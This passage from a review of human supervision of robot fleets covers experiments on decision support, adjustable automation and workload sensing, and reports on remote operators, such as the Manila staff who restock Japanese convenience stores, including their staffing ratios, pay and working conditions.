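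After training with this system, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of attempts at four tasks. Zhai and colleagues describe no comparison with two people who both did everything, so this result does not show that the division of roles was responsible. The ratio of six robots per person depends on having the robots close together. In a hospital with twelve robots on eight floors, one person could not watch them all from the corridor, but a remote operator could handle the robots while someone on site dealt with jammed carts and blocked doors.

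Such a pair would have to agree on what is happening, and distance makes this harder. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) had eight pairs of people drive two simulated robots, one per person, through a damaged nuclear plant. Pairs in the same room with a shared display finished in an average of 293 seconds. With the same display but in separate places, they took 352 seconds, and their average workload score rose from 38.2 to 57.7. Pairs in the same room who could see only their own robot's display took longest, at 385 seconds. The effect of distance would probably be smaller in a hospital, because direct driving needs closer coordination than an occasional request to move a bed. But a nurse who could see the robot's camera feed on a phone would at least know which bed the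 operator meant.

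## Experiments on decision support and adjustable automation

An operator who receives a help request still has to work out what the robot should do. Software can help by recommending an action, doing part of the task, or taking on more of it as the operator gets busier.

### Three ways to help one stuck robot

The robot with the blood samples, stuck behind a parked bed, shows how these differ.

| Type of help | What the software does | What the operator does |
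|---|---|---|
| Recommends an action | Ranks a four-minute detour above waiting and gives its reasons | Checks the recommendation, then approves it or chooses something else |
| Takes over part of the task | Turns the camera towards the bed, and drives the detour once the operator has chosen it | Decides between waiting and the detour |
| Changes its level of help | Leaves everything to the operator at a quiet hour, but reroutes the robot by itself at lunchtime, when five others are waiting | Handles the robot if there is time, and otherwise reads a report afterwards |

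Software that recommends an action provides decision support. Adjustable automation can also move the choice from the person to the software and back during a shift.

Wong and Seet, in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, divide a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and suggest adjusting the automation of each part separately. For the parked bed, these parts are pointing the camera, recognising the bed, choosing the detour and driving it. Mistakes in the early parts are the hardest to catch. An operator can see a bad detour on the map, but the screen won't show a nurse who is about to move the bed if the camera is pointing away from her.

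Software meant to advise a supervisor can end up making the decisions. *NeBula* (2021) describes Copilot, an assistant that schedules tasks and guides decisions for one person supervising a team of robots that explore tunnels and caves. During field tests, supervisors came to let Copilot handle several decisions that they could have made themselves. This reflects trust in the software but does not show that its decisions were good.

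### Advice on which robot to help next

An operator with several stuck robots has to choose which one to help before fixing any of them. In *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2018), 48 students each supervised six simulated rescue robots for 15 minutes. As in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, some saw a full list of robots and others saw one request at a time, with the quickest repair first. The single-request queue was stricter than advice because operators could not decline the request it showed them.

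The researchers also varied how reliably the software detected failures. For half of the students in each group, it reported 90 per cent of failures, and for the rest it reported 50 per cent. Each robot's route contained four failures, 24 in total, so about 12 produced no request at the lower reliability. The students knew that the software was imperfect.

People who saw one request at a time performed steadily at both finding victims and fixing robots, regardless of reliability. One possible reason is that the list marked working robots in green. A robot with an undetected failure presumably stayed green, which would reassure anyone who trusted the list. The one-request display showed nothing about working robots, so it gave people less reason to assume that all was well. Steady performance is not necessarily better, however, and the earlier experiments found no clear advantage in letting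 software choose the order.

Advice also has to include something the operator can act on. Chien and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cummings and colleagues in which a display warned drone supervisors of upcoming clashes in their schedules. Warnings without a proposed solution were no more helpful than having no such display. For an indoor fleet, "three robots will need you at 12:10" is therefore probably less useful than "release robot 4 now, because it will take ten seconds".

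### Cameras that move by themselves

Looking around through a robot's cameras takes effort, so it is an obvious part of the task to automate. In *Active Telepresence Assistance for Supervisory Control*, Valiton, Baez and colleagues tested automated camera control on a humanoid nursing robot that sorted five cups. The robot had a fixed wide-angle camera on its head and a movable one on its free hand. Fourteen participants answered arithmetic questions while supervising the robot, and before each action they had to say whether it was about to make a mistake and how sure they were. The researchers planted 11 to 15 mistakes per trial, such as a badly aligned grip or a cup picked up out of order.

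Each person tried three arrangements: moving the hand camera and choosing the view themselves, choosing the view while the software moved the camera, and letting the software do both.

People decided faster and reported less mental demand and effort when the camera moved automatically, whether they or the software chose the view. Their accuracy in detecting mistakes did not change significantly. When the software chose the view, people were significantly less confident in their answers than in the other two arrangements, and their trust in the software fell after they used it. Ten of the 14 participants preferred to choose the view themselves and have the camera move automatically.

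The drop in confidence may have been sensible, since people have less reason to be sure when they approve an action based on a picture they didn't choose. Valiton and colleagues observed some people switching between cameras to detect a single mistake, and they recommend making it easy for operators to override the automatic choice.

An operator also has to know where an automatic camera is pointing. Wong and Seet retell a case from a rescue-robot competition in which the operator did not realise the camera was off centre. The team wasted more than half its running time and found fewer victims. For the robot behind the bed, software could keep the obstacle in view and show the camera's direction on the map, while the operator decides when to look behind the robot.

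### Letting the robot do the driving

*Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021) did not find that people noticed more when the robot drove itself, although automatic driving should free an operator to look around. In the experiment, 20 people visited a mock-up of a home through a telepresence robot, which is a video screen on wheels. With assisted driving, they steered with a mouse and the robot slowed down near obstacles. With autonomous driving, they clicked on a map and the robot found its own way, though they could take the controls at any time.

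In the simple task, people found the resident (played by another robot), exchanged greetings and returned to the charger. In the complex task, they checked the front door, the kitchen tap and a charger, and looked for tripping hazards on the floor.

| Measure | Simple task, assisted | Simple task, autonomous | Complex task, assisted | Complex task, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed every part, of 20 | 19 | 17 | 10 | 11 |
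| Self-rated success (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that more automation improved performance in the simple task and less automation improved it in the complex one. Participants' ratings of their own success and frustration fit this conclusion, but the number who completed every part does not, and if anything leans slightly the other way. These counts are hard to interpret because the researchers credited an autonomous trial to assisted driving if the participant drove by hand for more than half of it.

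In the complex task, 9 of the 20 people spotted a tripping hazard placed on the floor when the robot drove itself, compared with 8 when they steered. Most people missed it either way, so steering probably did not cause them to miss it. A patrol company that automates driving to help operators notice more should measure whether they do.

Twelve people took manual control of the autonomous robot, nine of them in the complex task. Some did so because the robot was stuck or had stopped at a bad angle, and others because they could not tell what it was doing. A line on the map showing the planned route might have prevented some of the latter interventions.

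### Help that changes with workload

No fixed division of work between operator and automation suits the whole day, because the help an operator needs at lunchtime leaves them too little to do at three in the morning. In *SAHRTA*, Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) present software that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts its help accordingly. They tested it on a simulated aircraft, not on service robots.

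Participants kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, reset lights and gauges that went out of range, balanced fuel tanks and retuned radios on request. Each task had its own screen, and participants walked between them. Monitoring the lights and gauges is the task closest to watching a fleet. A light or gauge went out of range once a minute in underload, five times a minute in normal load and 20 times a minute in overload, and the other tasks also became more demanding as the load rose. A reset within 15 seconds counted as a success.

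The software estimated workload in four steps:

1. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise.
2. Every five seconds, neural networks used the last 30 seconds of data to estimate different kinds of load, including mental, physical and speech load.
3. The software added these estimates together and classified the total as underload, normal load or overload.
4. Another network used the last three sets of estimates to predict how well the person would perform a minute later, on a scale from 0 to 1.

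The software could then adapt in two ways. To adapt autonomy, it took over every task the person was not working on. It did this after three overload estimates in a row or when predicted performance was below 0.70, and it gave the tasks back after three underload estimates or a prediction above 0.85. To adapt interaction, it changed how it and the person communicated. For example, it used a visual alert instead of a sound while the person was talking, and it sometimes let people retune the radio by voice. The voice control could not make recognition errors, because the software detected only that somebody was speaking and assumed they had said the right frequency.

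Eighteen people took part in 52.5-minute sessions. Ten had no adaptation, and the other eight had both kinds for half of the session and one kind for the other half. The table shows the share of lights and gauges reset in time.

| Adaptation | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Autonomy only | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| Interaction only | 92% | 99% | 76% |
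| Both | 100% | 95% | 75% |

Without adaptive autonomy, people did worse in underload and overload than under moderate workload, which is consistent with the research on idle operators. Adapting autonomy raised success by 31 percentage points in underload and 25 in overload.

These percentages rest on very little data. If the researchers divided the eight people evenly, only four worked with adaptation of autonomy alone. Each would have spent 7.5 minutes in underload with one event a minute, so the 100 per cent is based on about 30 lights and gauges. Heard and colleagues report no significance tests for these success rates, and they compare adaptation with no adaptation across different people. They also do not state whether the rates include lights that the software reset itself. If the rates do, part of the improvement came from the software, not the operator.

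The results for interaction adaptation are easier to interpret, because the software did none of the monitoring for these participants. It alerted them when something was out of range, at a suitable moment and in a suitable form. Their success rate in underload was 23 points higher than without adaptation, so good alerts may have provided much of the benefit. This fits the earlier evidence on robots that request help. Combining both adaptations was not clearly better than using one. In overload, participants with both kept the fuel tanks in range only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent without adaptation and over 90 per cent with either alone.

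People rated their workload during overload significantly lower with adaptation (15.2 versus 18.7, on a scale from 6 to 30). Their NASA-TLX scores after the session were practically the same, at 60.2 and 60.0.

An indoor fleet would also have to allow for the delay, because three estimates take at least ten seconds to accumulate and each covers the previous 30 seconds. Such software could help during a lunchtime rush but not with a lift door that closes in five seconds. Faster switching also has a drawback. Heard and colleagues point out that if automation keeps turning on and off, people have to keep checking which tasks are theirs.

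*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a larger experiment on moving tasks between a person and software. The 24 participants identified more targets and followed procedures better than people in an earlier experiment without this help, but they did not neutralise significantly more vehicles. Because the comparison group came from an earlier experiment, the improvements may be due to other differences between the groups.

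### How software can detect overload

Adaptive help depends on recognising overload, and sensors on the body may be a poor way to do it. In *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* (Odoh, Landowska and colleagues, 2024), 35 people used a robot arm to move a ring along a wire without touching the wire, while listening to a series of digits. At the easiest level they said "yes" to every digit, and at the hardest they compared each digit with the one three places earlier. Sensors recorded skin conductance, pulse and blood oxygen in the front of the brain.

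Skin conductance and pulse rate differed slightly between driving the arm and standing still, but not between easy and hard digit tasks. The brain measurements distinguished some levels of the digit task while people stood still, but failed to do so while they drove the arm, which is when an adaptive system would need the information.

The arm's movements did reveal the heaviest load. Between the easiest and hardest digit tasks, its average speed fell by 15 per cent, its power by 25 per cent and its energy use by 26 per cent. Neither the number of times the ring touched the wire nor the smoothness of the movement changed significantly. People apparently protected their accuracy by slowing down, so a company that monitored only errors would have missed the overload.

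Average power differed significantly between tasks, but individual values varied too much to reliably identify overload in one person at one moment. Power averaged 1.93 watts with the easiest task and 1.45 with the hardest, with standard deviations of 0.99 and 0.82. If the values followed a bell curve, software that used a single minute's power to choose between these two difficulty levels would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Comparing operators with their own usual speed should work better, because part of the spread comes from differences between people.

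Heard and colleagues prefer workload estimates to performance measures because performance is hard to measure in changing environments and does not show which kind of load is the problem. Their estimates required both measurements of the person's body and information about the current task, which the software inferred from the person's last keystroke or joystick movement.

The software that manages an indoor fleet already records useful signs of overload, such as the number of waiting requests and the time the operator takes between opening a request and sending an instruction. If an operator who normally clears a blocked corridor in one minute has taken two minutes for each of the last four, the software could reasonably offer more help. Four unusually difficult corridors would cause the same delays, so the software should offer help before it takes over any task. Underload is harder to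 detect this way because an operator with no requests produces no response times.

### When intervention does harm

Operators with spare time can also cause problems by intervening when they should not. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices sometimes sent a robot to a worse location. The paper also cites earlier work on how supervisors' errors and interruptions reduce performance.

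Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, compared helpful and harmful involvement in a simulation of robots at a nuclear site. No people took part. The chance that a robot failed a task depended on the task's difficulty and the radiation the robot had already absorbed, both on a scale up to 100:

$$\text{chance of failure} = \frac{\text{radiation} + \text{difficulty}}{200}$$

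In "collaboration", a simulated operator took over one robot's task, which reduced the difficulty to a third of its original value. For a new robot and a task of difficulty 60, this would cut the chance of failure from 30 to 10 per cent. In "intervention", the operator took a robot away for another purpose, so its task failed and another robot had to do it. The table shows averages for the version with central planning, in which a run could complete at most seven requests.

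| Operator's role | Requests completed, 4 robots | Failed tasks, 4 robots | Requests completed, 10 robots | Failed tasks, 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.85 | 9.5 | 6.45 | 6.3 |
| Collaboration | 6.37 | 5.3 | 6.88 | 3.6 |
| Intervention | 3.85 | 17.9 | 6.20 | 14.2 |

The simulation found that collaboration helped and intervention did harm, but both results follow from its assumptions, so they are not evidence that real operators have these effects. The simulation is more informative about team size. Taking robots away reduced completed requests by two in a team of four but by only 0.25 in a team of ten, because the larger team had other robots to finish the job. A hospital with three delivery robots should therefore be more careful than one with thirty about letting an operator borrow one to look at something.

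A person's state of mind also affects how often they interrupt a robot. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people tracked a target on a screen while supervising a robot that collected objects. The robot could work alone or ask for assistance, and the person could let it continue or interrupt it. A model fitted to their behaviour suggests that people interrupted more during difficult collections when their trust and engagement were low. The researchers used the model to decide when the robot should ask for assistance, and this worked better than a simpler rule for most participants. Fleet software could similarly explain a robot's plan before a difficult manoeuvre, when an operator who doubts the robot is most likely to stop it.

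### What the operator loses

The main objection to this help is that it removes the work that keeps operators competent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a person, who then faces the hardest problems without the routine work that kept their skills fresh. That person also has to monitor a system that rarely fails, which people do badly.

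Automation can cause operators to lose skill, awareness of a robot's situation, or both. An operator who has not matched a robot's sensor readings to a map for six months may have forgotten how. Even one who did it yesterday may not know why a robot is lost if the software handled its last three problems without involving anyone. Training can restore skill, but an operator who is out of the loop in this way would still not know what happened in the last ten minutes.

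Staffing that relies on the software makes the problem worse. In the earlier queueing example, 20 delivery robots produced about 19 requests an hour, each taking two minutes to resolve. If software resolved nine requests in ten, a company could assign the operator 200 robots for about the same amount of work. If that software then stopped working, requests would start arriving at about 200 an hour, and even a perfectly skilled operator could resolve only 30.

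The other part of the objection is that operators may rely too much on the software. Suppose the software makes a recommendation for each of the 150 requests in a shift and 5 per cent are wrong. An operator who approves everything lets seven or eight wrong instructions through. Checking each recommendation for 20 seconds would take 50 minutes and, if the operator caught four out of five errors, would prevent six. That is more than eight minutes of checking per prevented error, so a busy operator has an understandable reason to stop, particularly if most errors only delay a robot by three minutes. But an operator who stops checking would also let through the rare error that could injure somebody.

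The aircraft and rescue-robot sessions were too short to show how fast these losses develop. To measure lost skill, researchers would need people to work with the software for months and then handle the same faults without it.

### Whether the losses can be prevented

One remedy is to show operators the evidence and uncertainty behind each recommendation, so that they know which ones to check. In the example, suppose the software marks 30 of the 150 recommendations as doubtful, and these include four-fifths of the errors. Checking only those 30 would take ten minutes and prevent about five errors, nearly as many as checking everything. But the other 120 would still contain one or two errors, and operators would be even less likely to look for them. The method works only if the software's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

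In the nursing-robot experiment, people were more confident when they chose the view, which supports giving them control over what evidence they see. Their accuracy did not change significantly, so the experiment does not show that this control prevents over-reliance. Chien and colleagues told people that the failure detector was imperfect, but a general warning does not identify which robot has failed unnoticed. An indoor system could instead show when it last confirmed that each robot was working.

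Another response is to keep operators in practice. The software could give them some real requests that it could have resolved itself, or show them recorded faults during quiet periods. The aircraft experiment did something similar by returning the joystick task to participants during underload. They monitored more successfully than people who had no adaptation and whose joystick task stayed automatic. It is encouraging that the extra work did not visibly harm monitoring, but the evidence is weak because the sample was tiny and it is unclear who reset the lights. The experiment also did not test whether practice preserves skill. With recorded faults, the company would also know the right answer and could measure how often operators approve a bad recommendation. These exercises should stop as soon as a real request arrives.

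Operators could also give their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. They could not then approve a recommendation without having looked at the problem, but they would lose most of the time the software saves because they would have to do the full analysis first. A company could ask for the operator's judgement on one request in ten, and always before an action that might injure somebody. The nursing-robot participants judged every action themselves, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw a recommendation first, so it did not test this idea.

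Such tests are more urgent when the advice comes from a language model, because a model can write a persuasive reason for a wrong detour as easily as for a right one. A written explanation might therefore increase over-reliance instead of reducing it. A camera image of the blocked corridor would be safer evidence, because the operator can compare it with the recommendation. In a 2026 experiment, Ekpo and colleagues used language models to write help requests, but they measured whether people could follow the messages, not whether people would reject a wrong one.

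No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given language-model advice to people supervising several robots and tested any of these three replies. A useful experiment would include wrong recommendations among many good ones and compare advice alone, advice with an image and a stated level of confidence, and advice shown only after the operator's own judgement. It would record correct decisions, time and missed problems on other robots, since an operator who checks one recommendation carefully leaves the rest of the fleet unattended. It should then switch the advice off without warning and measure how well each group performs without it.

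## Reports from working fleets and their operators

Operators of commercial fleets supervise robots for whole shifts, month after month, and no experiment has reproduced this. Public information about their jobs comes mainly from company announcements, job adverts and journalism. These sources describe real conditions but rarely include the methods behind their figures.

### Restocking Tokyo shops from Manila

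The most detailed account concerns robot arms that refill the drinks shelves of Japanese convenience stores from the chilled room behind them. Telexistence, the Tokyo company that makes them, says that its software normally controls the robots, but that an operator can take control over the internet after a restocking failure. In a later announcement, Telexistence gave two typical causes of failure, a miscalculation by the software and an item that has fallen or is out of place. The operator puts on virtual-reality glasses and corrects the problem manually. Each operator supervises many robots but helps each one by teleoperation, the most demanding form of involvement.

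In May 2022, the company advertised for part-time operators who would each look after several robots. SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted, wages start at 1450 yen per hour* (2022) reported the advert. The starting hourly wage was worth about 11 dollars at the time. Operators now work in Manila for Astro Robotics, a Philippine company. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents this as cheaper and more efficient than moving Filipino workers to Japan.

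The news site Rest of World described the Manila office in 2025. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines* quotes the opening of its report, in which about 60 young men and women work around the clock, monitoring and controlling robots in the back rooms of more than 300 shops. Other outlets relayed more details from the same report. According to Exame (2025), employees said that one person could supervise up to 50 robots at once, and the robots needed human help in about 4 per cent of situations. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* adds that there are about 50 interventions in an eight-hour shift, each lasting up to five minutes.

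Workers reported the number of robots per person, which makes it more believable than a company brochure's figure as a description of a busy or thinly staffed shift. But nobody outside the two companies appears to have measured it.

### What the 4 per cent counts

The outlets that relay the report disagree about what the 4 per cent measures, which matters a great deal for staffing. Exame refers to 4 per cent of situations, while Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* says the robots falter 4 per cent of the time, and Holistic News says they work autonomously 96 per cent of the time.

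The 50 reported interventions lasted at most five minutes each, so they took at most 250 minutes in total, or about 1 per cent of the time that 50 robots spend in the shops during a 480-minute shift. If operators controlled each robot for 4 per cent of the shift, the robots would need 960 minutes of help, and one person would have to steer two robots at every moment.

The share of time could still be right if it counts only the time the robots spend restocking. The 250 minutes of help would then correspond to 6,250 minutes of work, or about two hours per robot per shift. This is possible, since Telexistence estimates that each robot replaces one to three hours of human work a day, and a robot may well take longer than a person to restock the same shelves.

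If the 4 per cent is a share of cases, 50 interventions would correspond to 1,250 cases per shift. With 50 robots, that is 25 cases each, or 75 in a day of three shifts. A case could then hardly be a single drink, because shelving 75 drinks a day would probably not save a shop an hour of work. It could be a whole batch of drinks, or it could be a single drink if the operator had far fewer robots. With five robots, each would handle 250 drinks in a shift.

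The percentage probably refers to the share of restocking attempts, because Telexistence describes remote control as a response to a failed attempt. However, the published figures do not confirm this or show what counts as an attempt. For anyone planning a similar fleet, the number of interventions per shift and their length are more useful than the percentage, which cannot be converted into working time without them.

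### How many robots each person has

If each of the 300 shops has one robot, the 60 workers average five robots each, but employees reported up to 50 robots per person. Both numbers can be right, because a service that runs around the clock needs several employees to staff each operator position.

Keeping one operator on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If the 60 workers are the entire staff, about 14 are on duty at a time, before allowing for holidays and training, and each has about 21 robots. If all 60 were on duty at once, each would have five robots, and the company would need about 250 employees to keep this up day and night. At 50 robots per person, six people could cover all 300 shops at a time, and about 25 employees could cover all the shifts. The remaining employees might be training, supervising others or doing different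 work.

At the reported intervention rate, an operator with 50 robots would have to intervene once every 9.6 minutes on average. If each intervention took the full five minutes, utilisation would be 52 per cent, below the 70 per cent rule of thumb. In the queueing model used for the delivery robots, each robot would then wait about five minutes on average for the operator. If interventions took half as long, the wait would be under a minute. A five-minute delay is usually acceptable for a drinks shelf, but it might not be for a hospital robot carrying blood samples.

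These estimates use second-hand numbers and assume that "50 times" refers to one operator's shift. They also exclude time spent watching robots that have not failed.

### Why a staffing ratio is not fan-out

A staffing ratio, unlike fan-out, is the number of robots a company has for each person it chooses to count. With 50 interventions spread over 50 robots, each robot needs five minutes of help once in a shift, so the simple fan-out formula gives 96 robots, about twice the reported 50. The company may have judged that waits become too long beyond 50, or it may never have needed one person to take more.

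A hypothetical company with 200 indoor robots shows how widely honestly reported robot-to-staff ratios can vary. It has four operators on duty for 16 hours a day and two at night, which takes 560 hours a week, or 14 full-time operators. It also employs four shift leaders, who take over difficult cases, and six technicians, who travel to broken robots. During the day, half of the robots are charging or idle.

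| What the company counts | Robots per person |
|---|---|
| Operators on duty at night | 100 |
| Operators on duty by day | 50 |
| Operators on duty by day, and only the robots that are working | 25 |
| All operators on the payroll | 14 |
| All operators, shift leaders and technicians | 8 |

A vendor would probably quote one of the first two rows in a sales brochure. A buyer needs the last row to see what the service costs. A researcher studying how much an operator can handle needs the third row, along with the number of requests and how long they took.

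The first row looks impressive because it reflects quiet night hours, when few robots need help. Second-line support is easy to overlook because it handles only a small share of cases. At Cognicept, for example, counting the line manager turns a team of five operators into six people. If that team supervised 100 robots, the ratio would fall from 20 robots per person to about 17.

Even the last row leaves out the customers' employees on site. If they spend five minutes a day on each robot, 200 robots take up nearly 17 hours a day, or the work of about three more full-time people. The robot company doesn't pay these employees, so it doesn't count them in any of its ratios.

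### The work left for people on site

*Attune* notes that interventions with robots are often physical, such as clearing an obstacle or keeping a bystander from harm. Pavement delivery robots, which it lists among the common uses of remote monitoring, are a clear example because nobody is waiting beside them. If a wheel comes off or a robot tips over on a kerb, a remote operator can identify the problem within seconds, but then someone has to drive there. One trip could take longer than handling an hour's worth of remote requests. A company that reported only its remote operators would leave out the slowest and most expensive part of the rescue.

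Indoors, people are usually nearby, so the same work takes a few minutes and is harder to notice. A porter pushes a cart aside, or a shop assistant picks up a can that has rolled out of the robot's reach. Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation illustrated how such minutes can add up for a ward.

Companies say the robots save local staff time. NVIDIA, whose hardware runs the restocking robots, says that shop workers gain time for more complex tasks such as serving customers. The estimate of one to three hours saved per robot per day also comes from the manufacturer. Checking it would require timing the shop's staff before and after the robot arrived, including the time they spend helping it. If the robot needed 15 minutes of help a day, a one-hour saving would shrink by a quarter and a three-hour saving by a twelfth.

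Robots may also shift skilled work between sites instead of removing it. All Nippon Airways has begun using telepresence robots so that experienced staff at Kansai airport can guide passengers at other airports through check-in, as Japan Today's *ANA launches inter-airport remote passenger support via telepresence robots* reports. The airline wants to share scarce skills among several airports as demand from tourists grows. An employee guiding a passenger can do little else, so the benefit comes from being able to help at other airports between passengers. This arrangement is closer to the pooled queue in the mathematical models than to one person watching fifty robots.

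### Pay, shifts and headsets

According to Exame, the Manila operators earn between 250 and 315 dollars a month, about as much as call-centre agents there. At 40 hours a week, this is less than two dollars an hour, compared with the 11 dollars in the 2022 advert. Companies can therefore save a lot on wages even if each operator does not supervise many robots. At one-sixth of the wage, a company could employ several times as many operators for the same money, so the cheapest arrangement need not be the one that overloads them most.

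Astro Robotics' undated job advert, *Robot Operator*, offers an entry-level rate of 19,800 pesos, presumably a month, which is about 340 dollars at 58 pesos to the dollar. Applicants need a college degree, though new graduates are welcome. They must accept changing shifts and weekend work, and commute daily to an office in Pasay, Metro Manila, to operate the robots remotely.

In the advert, the company also promises paid training, paid overtime and health cover once an employee becomes permanent. Exame describes the workers as contractors without health or pension benefits. Both accounts could be accurate if the reporters spoke to people who were not yet permanent, or if conditions changed between the report and the advert. What the company offers new applicants may also differ from what its current staff receive.

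Virtual reality adds a strain that an ordinary screen does not. Rowel Atienza, a professor of machine learning at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that repeatedly putting on the headset can be exhausting because it suddenly cuts people off from their surroundings, and that this could cause accidents. Outsource Accelerator lists cybersickness (nausea or dizziness from virtual reality) among the risks of the job. An operator who intervened 50 times in a shift would put the headset on and take it off 50 times. The laboratory studies of switching measured the delay when people changed tasks on one screen, and none of them also changed where people seemed to be.

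Workers who control robots continuously have reported worse symptoms. DigiconAsia describes operators at Tesla who wore motion-capture suits and headsets for seven-hour shifts and complained of neck and back pain and severe motion sickness. They moved a robot with their own bodies all day, so their experience doesn't carry over directly to somebody who does this for a few minutes at a time. But the reported interventions in Manila could add up to as much as four hours a shift. A fleet operator who corrects a delivery robot with a mouse avoids the problem.

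The operators' work may also be temporary. Telexistence passes records of their interventions to Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains robot-control software. Telexistence says it aims to fully automate these manual tasks, and cites the recovery of drinks that have rolled over inside the shelf as an example of an error that was hard to automate. The operators are therefore producing training data for software that could replace them. If the software learns the simpler recoveries first, operators will receive fewer but harder requests. A staffing plan based on this year's handling times would then allow too little time per request next year, even if the total amount of work fell.

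Lionel Robert, a professor of robotics at the University of Michigan, sees a loss of status as well, because people who once did the job now watch a machine do it. He expects people to remain necessary. Robert is an outside expert, and the operators may feel differently about a job that some of them took instead of answering calls.

### What operators say about the work

First-hand accounts from people who supervise hospital, cleaning or security robots appear very rare. In an article reposted by Predictive Analytics World, a remote helper identified as Tejeda describes what he does when a robot has lost its position, for example because someone has moved it. He looks through the camera for a landmark, such as a painting on a wall, and turns the robot's estimated position on the map to match.

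The account shows how much local knowledge a routine rescue can require. The painting helps only if the operator knows where it hangs or can find it on the map. An operator who covers one hotel will learn its location in a week, but one who covers forty buildings may have to search for it every time. The company running a fleet could shorten the search by saving a few labelled pictures of each corridor, though it would have to replace them whenever the corridor is redecorated.

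The same article describes remote helpers who work from bedrooms, sofas and kitchen tables, unlike the operators in Pasay. Working from home spares people the journey, but there is no colleague at the next desk to take over when two robots need help at once, and unfinished cases may be harder to hand over at the end of a shift. A robot's history often explains its behaviour, so the morning operator should not have to rediscover what the night operator already knows, such as that robot 7 has stopped twice at the same door. No interviews with indoor fleet operators about handovers, stress or how their work is monitored appear to be available.

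Part of the reason may be that companies prefer to present their robots as autonomous. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a demonstration in which a humanoid robot hugged its presenter on request, while a person with a headset controlled every movement out of the audience's sight. That was a stage show, not a commercial fleet, but it is still a good reason to ask what a company means by "autonomous", since the word can cover anything from a robot that works all day without human help to one that needs it every hour.

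### Where people look when they watch two robots

The 2026 *Attune* study combined interviews, which depend on what people remember noticing, with eye tracking, which records where they looked. The Attune tool tracks a person's gaze while they watch robots' camera feeds, then prompts them to explain why they looked from one feed to another. Its developers hope designers will use the answers to adjust how robots behave, so that a robot doing something harmless does not distract an operator from one doing something risky.

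Twelve people from a university campus took part, none of them fleet operators. The researchers had recorded a wheeled robot with a gripper at work in a kitchen, in a living room and in a hallway, where it searched for a missing person. They played two recordings at once to imitate a pair of robots. Each robot had three views, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper, so the screen showed six pictures. Each participant watched one setting for eight minutes and spoke aloud to the robots to stay engaged.

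Afterwards, the participants reviewed some of their gaze shifts from the last five minutes. The software replayed each shift, starting five seconds before it, and the participants explained why they had left one view and why they had gone to the other. They also marked each shift as deliberate or as a reaction to something that caught their eye. Language models then grouped the explanations into patterns, which the participants could correct, and proposed explanations for further shifts.

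To find out which activities drew people from one robot to the other, the researchers calculated an attraction score:

$$\text{attraction score} = \frac{\text{activity's share of gaze shifts to the robot}}{\text{activity's share of the session's time}}$$

If a robot spent 10 per cent of a session gripping and 20 per cent of the looks occurred during that time, gripping would score 2. A score of 1 means that an activity attracted as many looks as expected from its duration.

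Fine arm and gripper movements and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. This is awkward for people who supervise delivery robots, which spend their day driving and are usually standing still when they need help. One participant reported getting bored when a robot got stuck and becoming interested again when it seemed to have found a new object.

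The result supports having robots request help, since people may not look at a stopped robot otherwise. It does not show that people generally overlook stopped robots. Nobody had asked the participants to find faults, and fleet operators would have more reason to look at a stopped robot because a stop means a late delivery.

People who watched the same setting agreed more about which actions were interesting than the whole group did. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For actions, it was 0.24 across all twelve people and between 0.54 and 0.70 within the three settings. For movements such as turning the wrist, overall agreement was only 0.14 and not statistically significant. A designer could probably test a few people to find out what draws attention in a particular building, but should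 not expect the answer to hold in another building.

These differences are uncertain, because only four people watched each setting and each saw a different pair of clips. Talking may also have changed where they looked, and some chatted to the robots continuously while others spoke only to warn them.

When participants ranked what had guided their gaze, six of the twelve put the robot's behaviour first, four chose something visible in the scene, and only two chose the task. One of the other ten explained that most of the time they could not tell what the robot was trying to do. A caption with the robot's current goal might have helped, much as labels above robots reduced mental demand in the experiment by Patel and colleagues.

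The explanations are less reliable than the gaze records. Participants already knew how each clip had ended, and one could not tell whether the replay helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Another said the software's suggested explanations saved time but increased the mental effort, and thought they would have to be right 80 or 90 per cent of the time to be worth having. The researchers did not test how accurate the suggestions were. They also did not change a robot's behaviour to see whether an operator's attention improved, so the practical benefit is unproven.

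A company that adopted such a tool would own a detailed record of where each employee looks. The researchers warn that repeated sessions could produce a profile of a worker, which an employer might use for surveillance. They recommend limiting who can see the data and how long it is kept. Gaze is a poor measure of diligence, since an operator who rightly trusts a help request may hardly look at the other feeds. If a manager rewarded operators for scanning all six views evenly, they would probably learn to do that, whether or not it helped them find faults.

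### When many robots need help at once

No indoor operator appears to have published a record of a surge in requests that shows when each one arrived and how long each robot waited. Two Tugs did block each other in San Francisco, as the nurses reported, but the incident involved only those two robots and nobody timed it.

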